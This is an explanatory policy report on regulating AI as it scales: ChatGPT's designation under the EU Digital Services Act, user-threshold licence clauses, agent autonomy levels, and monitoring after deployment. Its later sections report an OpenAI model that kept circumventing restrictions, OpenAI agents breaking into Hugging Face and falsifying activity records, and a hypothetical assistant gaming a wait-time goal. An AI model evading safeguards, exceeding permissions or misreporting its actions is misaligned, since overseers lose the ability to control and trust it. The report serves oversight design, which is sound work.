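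The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. Some early reports, including MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gave the end of November, but the four months for compliance, counted from 31 August, run to the end of December.

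### Who counts as a user

Under the DSA, an active user of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information on the service's interface (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). OpenAI's user count covers ChatGPT's search features, so it leaves out people who only chat with the model.

The Commission can prescribe a method for counting users but hasn't done so, and the count can depend heavily on the method. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a dispute over Stripchat, a website whose operator reported about 31 million monthly users in 2023. The operator had removed duplicate visits from people with several devices, then cut the remainder by 49% to exclude visitors who left after seeing one page. The Commission thought the data already excluded those visitors, so it rejected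 the cut and designated the site based on a figure of about 62 million. A year later, the operator recalculated the number for the same months as 37 million.

The EU's General Court sided with the Commission on 14 October 2026. It held that the Commission may reject a company's user count if it gives adequate reasons, and that only the data available at the time of the decision matter. The dispute no longer affected the site's current duties, because the Commission had ended the designation in May 2025, according to PPC Land (2026).

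*On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* (Garot, 2026) argues that earlier judgments should oblige the Commission to set a single method for counting users. Companies must publish the number for transparency, and the Commission also uses it to designate services and calculate their supervision fees. The October judgment, which came after the article, found that the lack of a method doesn't make the law too uncertain to apply. A single method would still prevent disputes over services near the threshold. It would have made no difference to ChatGPT, since half its latest figure would still be twice the threshold.

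### Why the Commission had to call it a search engine

The 45 million threshold applies only to online platforms and search engines. An online platform stores material from its users and distributes it to the public, as a social network does. ChatGPT mostly writes its own text and shows it to one person, so the remaining category was the search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that searches "in principle, all websites" in response to a query and returns results "in any format". If ChatGPT had fitted neither category, no number of users would have triggered the extra duties.

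The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. An official told Stieffatre that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X.

OpenAI must now assess the systemic risks of ChatGPT each year, including risks to users' mental health, to children and to elections, and take measures against them. It must pay for an independent annual audit, publish an archive of the advertisements it shows and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

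The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI must also carry out a risk assessment before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Crossing a user threshold therefore triggers a rule that applies when the system's functions change. This could matter a great deal for ChatGPT, which often gains new functions.

### Arguments over the classification

The definition's wording gives the Commission a good case, since a written answer is a result in some format. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law) in the EU's AI Act also mentions chatbots that search websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that people can make ChatGPT their browser's default search engine. Some websites block ChatGPT's search, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google doesn't cover every website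 either, and the words "in principle" allow for such gaps.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone. This interprets the definition too broadly, because a model that answers from its training searches no websites. On their interpretation, a language model running on a laptop without an internet connection would be a search engine.

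Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) relies partly on economic harm, arguing that chatbots take readers away from the publishers whose work they summarise. That may be a reason to regulate chatbots, but it doesn't show that a definition written in 2022 already covers them.

The main legal objection concerns the word "intermediary". In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini explains that the DSA was designed for services that are neutral towards other people's content. ChatGPT, however, writes much of what it returns. Bassini accepts that the phrase "in any format" may answer this objection, but no court had applied the definition to generative AI when the Verfassungsblog article appeared in February 2026.

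Critics also worry that the classification covers too little. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, the DSA should cover a request for the names of local election candidates but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the law in the European Parliament, fears that its strictest duties won't cover emotional dependency on the chatbot or manipulative design. If she is right, the designation could leave out many of the conversations behind OpenAI's distress figures.

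The risk assessment that the Commission requires for ChatGPT may cover the chat function as well as the search feature. The Commission designated ChatGPT by name, not just its search feature, and the assessment extends to "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think may include the chat function. Google's risk assessment for 2026 is a precedent for a broad assessment. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

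OpenAI writes the first version of its own risk assessment. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the social network. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and wants the Commission to settle what counts as a related system. Until it does, OpenAI has some room to interpret the term narrowly.

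Calling ChatGPT a platform might have helped OpenAI argue that it merely hosts the text its model writes, because EU law shields platforms from liability for material their users post. The search engine label also has a drawback. The DSA forbids online platforms to target advertisements using sensitive personal data, but TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI integrates advertisements into ChatGPT’s image generation feature* suggests that OpenAI may escape this ban. EU data protection law still restricts how OpenAI uses such data.

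### Almost two years between the number and the duties

ChatGPT search probably passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users well before the published figures showed it. If growth was steady between the six-month periods ending in March and September 2025, it did so early in 2025. A six-month average lags behind a rising count, and companies only have to publish it twice a year, so the first figure above the threshold appeared in October. The Commission then took ten months to decide on the category, and OpenAI got another four to comply. By the time the duties apply, almost two years will have passed since use crossed the threshold, and EU use will have grown about fourfold.

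Enforcement could add years to that. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for an inadequate risk assessment, according to PPC Land.

In the meantime, OpenAI had to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines for ChatGPT and, from August 2025, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It did not yet have the duties meant for services of ChatGPT's size.

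Monthly reporting would have shortened the first part of the delay. The longest part came from deciding the category, which the Commission could have done earlier. Vermeulen and Lemoine had published options for designating ChatGPT three years before, and it was clear from the 41.3 million users OpenAI reported for the period to March 2025 that ChatGPT would soon cross the threshold.

The EU could also change which duties apply while the Commission decides whether to designate a service. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must meet the stricter duties even while it contests them. The same rule in the DSA would have bound OpenAI from late 2025, but it would also have imposed large costs on a company whose legal category was still in doubt. The Verfassungsblog article cites estimates of $150 million and €260 million a year for one large platform. A reasonable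 compromise would be to require the risk assessment as soon as a service reports a figure above the threshold and delay the costlier duties until designation.

### Licences with a user limit

Some developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone can run the models on their own computers. The developers can't switch off those copies, so they set terms for their use mainly through a licence. Meta's Llama 4 licence (2025) and the licence for Kimi K2 (2025), a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both include terms that change above a set number of monthly users.

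| | Llama 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | More than 700 million monthly users | More than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Whose users count | Users of all products of the company and its affiliates | Users of the commercial product that contains the model |
| When the test applies | Once, for the calendar month before the version's release | For as long as the product uses the model |
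| What follows | The company must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta can refuse | The product must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" |

Suppose a start-up with 5 million monthly users builds a product on Llama 4 in 2025 and has 800 million three years later. It never needs Meta's permission for Llama 4, because only its user count at Llama 4's release matters, and it was below the limit then. But it would need permission for a later Llama version with the same clause if it was over the limit when that version came out. A company that had 701 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs Meta's permission even if it later shrinks to 10 million.

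If the start-up had used Kimi K2, it would have had to display the model's name once its product passed 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue. If both figures later fell below those limits, it would no longer have to display the name.

Counting users on a fixed date gives a growing company certainty, since it knows from the start that it won't lose the licence by growing. It also lets Meta require its largest existing rivals to negotiate before using the model. But a fixed date ignores later growth, and growth is the reason to count users if the aim is to limit harm. Moonshot's clause applies continuously, so it does respond to growth, but it only secures credit for the developer. Neither clause requires a company to test the model again when many more people use it.

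Either clause could also be hard to apply near its limit. Neither licence defines a monthly active user or requires a company to report its user numbers, and in the Stripchat dispute, counts for the same months differed by a factor of two.

If the health authority serves 5 million patients, it will stay far below the user limits of 45 million, 100 million and 700 million, however often those patients write. Only a term that counted sessions would reflect its growth from 100 sessions a day to a million.

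## Permissions and oversight as agents act more on their own

The health authority's assistant also became more autonomous, a change that counts of patients or sessions don't measure. It began by drafting replies for a clerk to approve, and two years later it books and cancels appointments by itself. The relevant terms are the agent's permissions and the rules on when a person must step in.

### Autonomy as a design choice

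An agent's autonomy depends partly on its capability, since a model that stops after ten minutes can't work through the night, whatever its settings. But developers also choose how much an agent does alone, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues. The paper separates autonomy from what the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy even if its only tool is a calculator, while an agent with many tools has less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

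The paper illustrates this with a single agent that has a fixed model and fixed tools and receives one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. It describes five ways a developer could have the agent respond, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
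| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the research | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for preferences and expertise | Comments, requests changes and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses sources and data alone, and stops only for obstacles or consequential steps | Says in advance which actions need approval, then approves or rejects them |
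| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report without asking anything | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and his co-authors recommend level 1 for high-stakes work where mistakes could do serious damage or someone must be legally accountable for them. Level 4 suits large numbers of minor decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though it may be justified in a closed environment or where human intervention demonstrably makes results worse.

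The scale fits the appointment assistant imperfectly. The clerk was an approver, so the cautious pilot would already be at level 4 of 5, even though the assistant could do almost nothing without her. The framework also defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is arguably the patient, who has no control over the assistant.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scale that describes this change better. At level A2, an agent needs approval or an equivalent outside confirmation before any consequential action. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The assistant moved from A2 to A3. The paper doesn't claim its levels are universal, and other scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale with a "consultant" level,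 at which the AI is the consultant and acts only when a person calls on it. At the level of the same name on Feng's scale, the person is the consultant and the agent leads. A contract that limits an agent to "level 3" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and his co-authors also propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It applies to one technical specification (the model, its prompts and its tools) in one operating environment. An outside body would issue the certificate. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

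1. The developer gives the issuer a working agent to test privately, together with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher.
2. The issuer runs its own tests to check the claims in the autonomy case.
3. If the agent passes, the issuer grants the certificate. Otherwise it asks for a revised agent or a revised case.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents can read it.

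A change to the specification or the environment can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues' examples include adding a tool that can alter a database and moving from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer must then repeat the procedure, although the issuer could handle minor updates faster.

Under such a scheme, granting write access to the calendar would have put the assistant's certificate in doubt the same day. The pilot's terms had no such provision. The scheme's drawback is that suppliers change prompts and models often, so an issuer without a quick way to handle small changes would spend most of its time on renewals.

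An agent's level is harder to test than to describe. The proposed method first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a required success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a person gives it more help in each round, starting with simple approvals, and its level depends on how much help it needs to succeed. This method could misjudge a careless agent that never consults anyone, because it might fail too many tasks to count as level 5 even though it acts alone and needs more supervision than most. The issuer would also have to check whether the agent stops when it should.

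*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, suggests scoring the code that runs an agent according to the impact the agent can have and the oversight it gets. Feng and colleagues accept this as a low-effort first check, but point out that code doesn't show how an agent and its user actually interact.

### Users who loosen the terms themselves

Users also decide how much an agent does alone, often by changing a setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. It also used a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. The sample covers far more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably join the actions into sessions.

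Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

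The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company takes this as a sign that capability alone didn't cause the rise, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. But time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching the work and stepping in rather than approving each step.

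Some of the difference may arise because heavy users were more willing to trust the agent from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

A company might adopt Claude Code on the understanding that its developers would approve what the agent did. If they behaved like Anthropic's users, its most experienced developers would soon be letting the agent act without their approval in two sessions out of five. This could happen without any change to the contract, the model or the default setting, so a review held whenever a new model came out could easily miss it.

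People also seem to oversee complex work less. In the sample of single actions, there was some human involvement in 87% of those that served the simplest goals and 67% of those that served the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Whether a person should approve every action

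Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve each action. It says this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that what matters is whether people can see what the agent is doing and intervene in time. The company sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run, but the objection doesn't depend on trusting the company. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could read every request carefully for that long. Feng and his co-authors worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4. They add that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky steps.

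The best argument for prior approval is that some actions can't be undone. If the assistant cancels an appointment and another patient takes the slot, interrupting the assistant afterwards doesn't help the first patient. Programmers can usually test code before they release it, which makes supervision after the fact easier. Anthropic accepts that the shift to this kind of supervision may be slower, or look different, in fields such as medicine, where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

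The interruption figures are also weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that interruptions prevented or came too late to prevent.

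A rule can instead require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If the same share of the assistant's million daily sessions included such an action, clerks would have 8,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, the requests would take about 267 hours and need 33 clerks, compared with more than 4,000 clerks to approve everything. The share could be much higher for a system that cancels appointments, but the authority could measure it.

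Someone still has to decide which actions belong on the list. Feng and his co-authors doubt that agents can reliably tell when an action is consequential enough to need approval. The authority would do better to have the calendar software refuse any cancellation that a clerk hasn't approved, so that the rule doesn't depend on the assistant's judgement.

### Permitted steps with an unwanted result

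Rules about single actions can fail even when every rule is sensible. Suppose the authority tells the assistant to shorten the average wait and lets it move appointments. The assistant could do this by repeatedly postponing patients who need long appointments, because more short ones fit into a day. It would have permission for each move, but the patients with the most complicated problems would wait longest, which the authority would never have agreed to.

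OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a more serious form of this problem. The company had designed a model to work alone for very long periods, and it gave the model to a limited group of its own staff and monitored what it did. Earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, but this one often kept looking for another way to reach its goal, including ways that OpenAI had tried to close off.

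The existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI found that a series of steps could each look acceptable and still add up to something nobody would have approved. Its tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour either. The company paused access to the model and changed four things:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
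- It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, because models had become worse at remembering them as the work went on.
- It added trajectory-level monitoring, in which a second system judges the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has looked at it.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that there had been no serious circumvention since.

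Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well this worked, because it published no detection rates and graded the severity of the missed cases itself. The replays were also an imperfect test, since the model doesn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. But the case shows that the terms for a short task may not be adequate for a long one, even if the agent has the same tools. OpenAI could correct the problem fairly easily because few people had access and it could withdraw that access at once. A pause would be much harder for a hospital that had already reorganised its staff around an agent.

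### A safeguard that depended on autonomy

An arrangement can instead apply a safeguard only once an agent can do enough on its own. OpenAI had such a term, or believed it did, and the term became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold called High for dangerous capabilities. A table in the framework lists the risks of a model that is High in cybersecurity and the safeguards it needs. One risk is that such a model could get past OpenAI's technical controls if it also has "long-range autonomy". This means it can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to amount to something like a cyberattack. One safeguard is protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. The table includes the autonomy condition in its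 entry for the risk but not in its entry for the safeguard.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording of OpenAI's safety framework ambiguous about when such a model needs misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of this in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as the TerminalBench benchmark. It monitored internal use only after the fact, which it considered inadequate for a formal report on misalignment safeguards.

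*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. If it did, OpenAI may also have breached California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked the autonomy in question and should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, had read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, and that proxy tests and its internal experts supported its view of the model. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

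The framework can be read either way. The safeguards column contains no condition, which favours the critics. A separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some support, because it lists a misalignment report as the response when a model with that ability is also rated High in a tracked category such as cybersecurity.

The evidence about the model was also mixed. According to OpenAI's system card, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

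OpenAI's treatment of the two uncertainties is harder to defend than its reading of the text. It applied the safeguards for High cybersecurity capability because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level, though it couldn't prove it had. But for autonomy, it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguard. The framework had already placed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", some of which nobody could yet measure rigorously. If a safeguard is required only after such an ability is proven, it may never apply. The EU's AI Act instead puts the burden of proof on the developer when there is a similar uncertainty.

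The question came back in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had apparently operated independently for days, and the Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were. These models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident doesn't settle what that model could do in February. It does suggest that the disputed condition had apparently been met by July, only about five months later. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

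OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument by tying the safeguards to the autonomy it allowed rather than to an ability it couldn't measure. A company knows how many hours an agent may run unsupervised, which accounts it can use and whether it can give work to other agents. A rule that required the safeguards for any session longer than, say, four hours would be easy to check, though it would need revising as models got faster and did more in that time.

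### Official guidance on agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents that plan, reason and act autonomously. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make people meaningfully accountable for it, put technical controls in place, and enable people to use it responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

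The framework is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework also covers agents that an organisation gets from third parties. If the health authority in the example were in Singapore, it couldn't treat the assistant's cancellations as solely its supplier's responsibility.

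Voluntary guidance has the advantage that its publisher can revise it quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore updated its framework on 20 May 2026, less than four months after issuing the first version. But the update doesn't oblige organisations to review permissions they have already granted.

More detailed schemes base the strictness of controls on an agent's level of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for organisations that build their own agents, adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It cites the standard levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation.

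The think tank interface also uses cars as a model for deciding who pays when something goes wrong. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. The think tank proposes that responsibility for AI agents should also shift towards developers and other upstream companies as users lose control. This is reasonable where the developer sets the level of autonomy, as a carmaker largely does. But a Claude Code user can turn off approvals with a setting, and somebody with access to the health authority's calendar gave the assistant permission to write to it. A liability rule based on autonomy would therefore need a record of who granted each permission, and when.

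## Monitoring a system after deployment

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of how a system behaves and how people use it after release. It has four steps: choosing what to measure, collecting the data, noticing a change, and telling someone with the power to act on it. If one step fails, the others achieve little. For example, a record of who granted each permission helps only if somebody reads it in time to act.

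Monitoring AI systems after deployment is a less settled practice than testing them before release. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. In the NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that participants lacked agreed standards and were often unsure what to monitor. The report collects opinions and doesn't test any methods, so it is stronger evidence about the difficulties people face than about which methods work.

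It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and what large-scale effects it has. None of these directly measures growth. The health authority's assistant could pass all six checks in the month somebody gave it write access to the calendar, so the authority also needs indicators of growth.

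### What to measure and who can see it

| What grows | Useful indicators | Who can observe them |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Inference compute per session, copies of the model running at once, model version | The supplier; the authority sees its bill and how long replies take |
| Users | Sessions a day, number of different patients, their ages and languages | The authority, from its patient records; the supplier sees messages but often not who wrote them |
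| Unattended work | Longest run without a person's input, share of actions that a clerk approves | Whoever runs the software around the model, which could be either |
| Permissions | Accounts and tools the assistant can change, who granted access and when | The authority's administrator |
| Incidents and near misses | Wrongly cancelled appointments, bookings that clerks reverse, actions that the calendar software blocks, complaints | Clerks and patients; the supplier, if somebody tells it |

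When a system works unattended, the authority should track its longest runs, because these can get longer while the typical run hardly changes, as happened in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Who the users are matters as much as how many there are, because the same error can do more damage once an assistant starts to serve children or frail patients.

Near misses should be counted separately from injuries. If the assistant tries to cancel an appointment without a clerk's approval and the calendar software blocks it, no patient is harmed, but the attempt shows what the assistant would have done with wider permissions. Near misses are also usually more common than injuries, so they give an earlier warning.

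NIST's workshop participants warned of two ways a choice of indicators can go wrong. One is Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to influence it. If the supplier's fee depends on a low number of reported errors, its staff have less reason to make reporting easy. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. The authority's software automatically counts the drafts that clerks correct, but it has no record of patients who gave up writing.

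### What a supplier cannot see in its customers' systems

A company that provides a model to other businesses receives their text and returns an answer, but it usually can't see what happens next. The appointment assistant's supplier may not know whether a clerk corrected the draft, whether the patient turned up, or whether another program acted on the reply. It also can't see permissions the authority has granted in its own calendar. The authority can see all of this, but it can't tell whether the supplier has changed the model or the amount of compute used per reply.

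Research that Rao and colleagues cite describes the same problem across the industry, where developers don't know how people use their models unless a customer monitors that use and reports it to them. Customers can't observe all use either, because their employees may use an AI service through personal accounts. A developer that publishes a model's weights may receive no data from the copies that others run.

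Agents can also interfere with the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records examined, all on a small scale. The authority should therefore take its record of bookings from the calendar software, where the assistant can't edit it, rather than from the assistant's own account.

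### How privacy limits collection

The messages are the most informative data about the assistant, but they contain patients' medical details. The authority may have no legal right to send them to the supplier, and suppliers often promise business customers not to inspect their data. Even without names, the time of a session and a description of what went wrong can identify a patient at a small clinic.

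One alternative is to share only totals and summaries, as Anthropic does with Clio, its tool for studying how people use its models. Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A weekly report that 2% of sessions concerned cancellations protects patients' privacy well but could easily hide three cancellations that delayed urgent treatment.

Some harms also appear only later. To learn that a wrong cancellation in March led to a late diagnosis in September, somebody has to link the session to the patient's later records. The authority could do this internally and tell the supplier only the number of cases and the type of fault. This would protect the patients' records, but the supplier would have less information for finding the cause.

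### Telling a real change from chance

Once data arrive, the authority needs a baseline and a rule for how large a departure from it should prompt someone to look. Suppose 1% of the assistant's drafts are wrong. In n sessions the expected number of wrong drafts is 0.01n, and chance alone makes the count vary around that figure with a standard deviation of

√(n × 0.01 × 0.99)

With the pilot's 700 sessions a week, the authority should expect seven wrong drafts, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. A weekly count as high as 12 would be within two standard deviations and give little reason to think that anything had changed. Under the pilot's rule of suspending the assistant after ten wrong drafts, chance alone would cause a suspension in about one week in six.

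At 7 million sessions a week, the expected number of errors is 70,000 and the standard deviation is about 263. A rise of less than 1% in the number of errors can therefore be distinguished from chance, even though it may be too small to matter. The authority has to decide how large a change is worth acting on, because a statistical test can't determine that.

A total can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose one session in a thousand is in Welsh, and a model update raises the error rate in those sessions from 1% to 3%. The 7,000 Welsh sessions a week would then contain 210 wrong drafts instead of 70. The extra 140 would be too few to notice within the total's normal weekly variation, but they would be obvious in a separate count of errors in Welsh sessions.

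All of this depends on somebody knowing which drafts were wrong. Rao and colleagues found that reliable answers for checking a system's output are often late, expensive or unavailable. During the pilot, the clerk who read every draft supplied these answers. When the authority stopped that review, it lost its best measure of the error rate.

### A thousand false alerts a day

The authority could instead have an automated monitor read every session and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 0.1% of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In the pilot, that means one false alert every ten days, which a clerk can easily check. At a million sessions a day, it means 1,000 false alerts daily. At six minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours, which is a day's work for 13 people.

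Real problems are much rarer. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a serious error, so there are ten a day at full scale, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Let s be the share of serious errors it catches, f the share of harmless sessions it flags, and p the share of sessions with a serious error. The share of alerts that are genuine is then

(s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

With these figures, the monitor's precision is about 0.9%, so more than 99 alerts in 100 are false. The formula doesn't include the number of sessions, so the monitor was just as imprecise during the pilot. The authority could not have noticed, because 100 days at pilot scale would have produced about ten false alerts and probably no serious errors. A pilot that shows a monitor rarely raises false alerts may therefore never test whether it catches serious errors.

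This table compares several ways the authority can deal with the alerts. The error rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Response | Alerts that people check each day | Hours of work | Serious errors found, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough reviewers to check every alert | 1,009 | 101 | 9 |
| Check a random tenth of the alerts | 101 | 10 | 1 |
| Add an automated second check that dismisses 95% of false alerts and 10% of genuine ones | 58 | 6 | 8 |
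| Set a stricter cut-off that flags 0.01% of harmless sessions and half the serious errors | 105 | 10.5 | 5 |

In theory, hiring reviewers finds the most errors, but the cost rises as use grows. Reviewers must also stay alert through more than 100 false alarms for each real one, and they could easily start dismissing alerts automatically.

Sampling one alert in ten takes little staff time and gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is, but it does little for individual patients because nobody looks at the other nine. The authority could also sample from all sessions to find faults the monitor misses. If staff read 1,000 random sessions a day, they would see about ten cases a day of a fault that affects 1% of sessions, but they would wait 100 days on average to see one that affects one session in 100,000.

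A stricter cut-off would let five serious errors a day pass without an alert, up from one. It is still the easiest change to make and perhaps the most tempting, because the number of alerts falls immediately and the service appears to have improved.

Automated triage looks best in the table, and AI developers already use it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little computation and sends only the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. Because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal, the first classifier can flag more exchanges. Together with newer models and other improvements, this reduced the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier system, with similar robustness. But at the authority, software would now dismiss about 950 alerts a day without anyone seeing them. If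 the second check had the same weakness as the first, nobody would find out. The authority should therefore have someone read a small random sample of the dismissed alerts, and retest the triage whenever volume rises sharply or the supplier changes the model.

### What monitoring costs in compute

Automated monitors need their own compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

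When OpenAI announced its monitoring system in August 2026, it required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the stronger GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring of all internal work with tools. OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and said this takes a significant amount of compute. It has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

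The compute needed to monitor a given share of an AI system's activity grows in proportion to the system's inference compute. If a company fixed its monitoring budget at 20% of this year's inference compute, and its inference compute then grew tenfold, the budget would cover only a tenth of the monitoring needed. A monitoring requirement should therefore specify the share of activity that must be monitored rather than a fixed budget.

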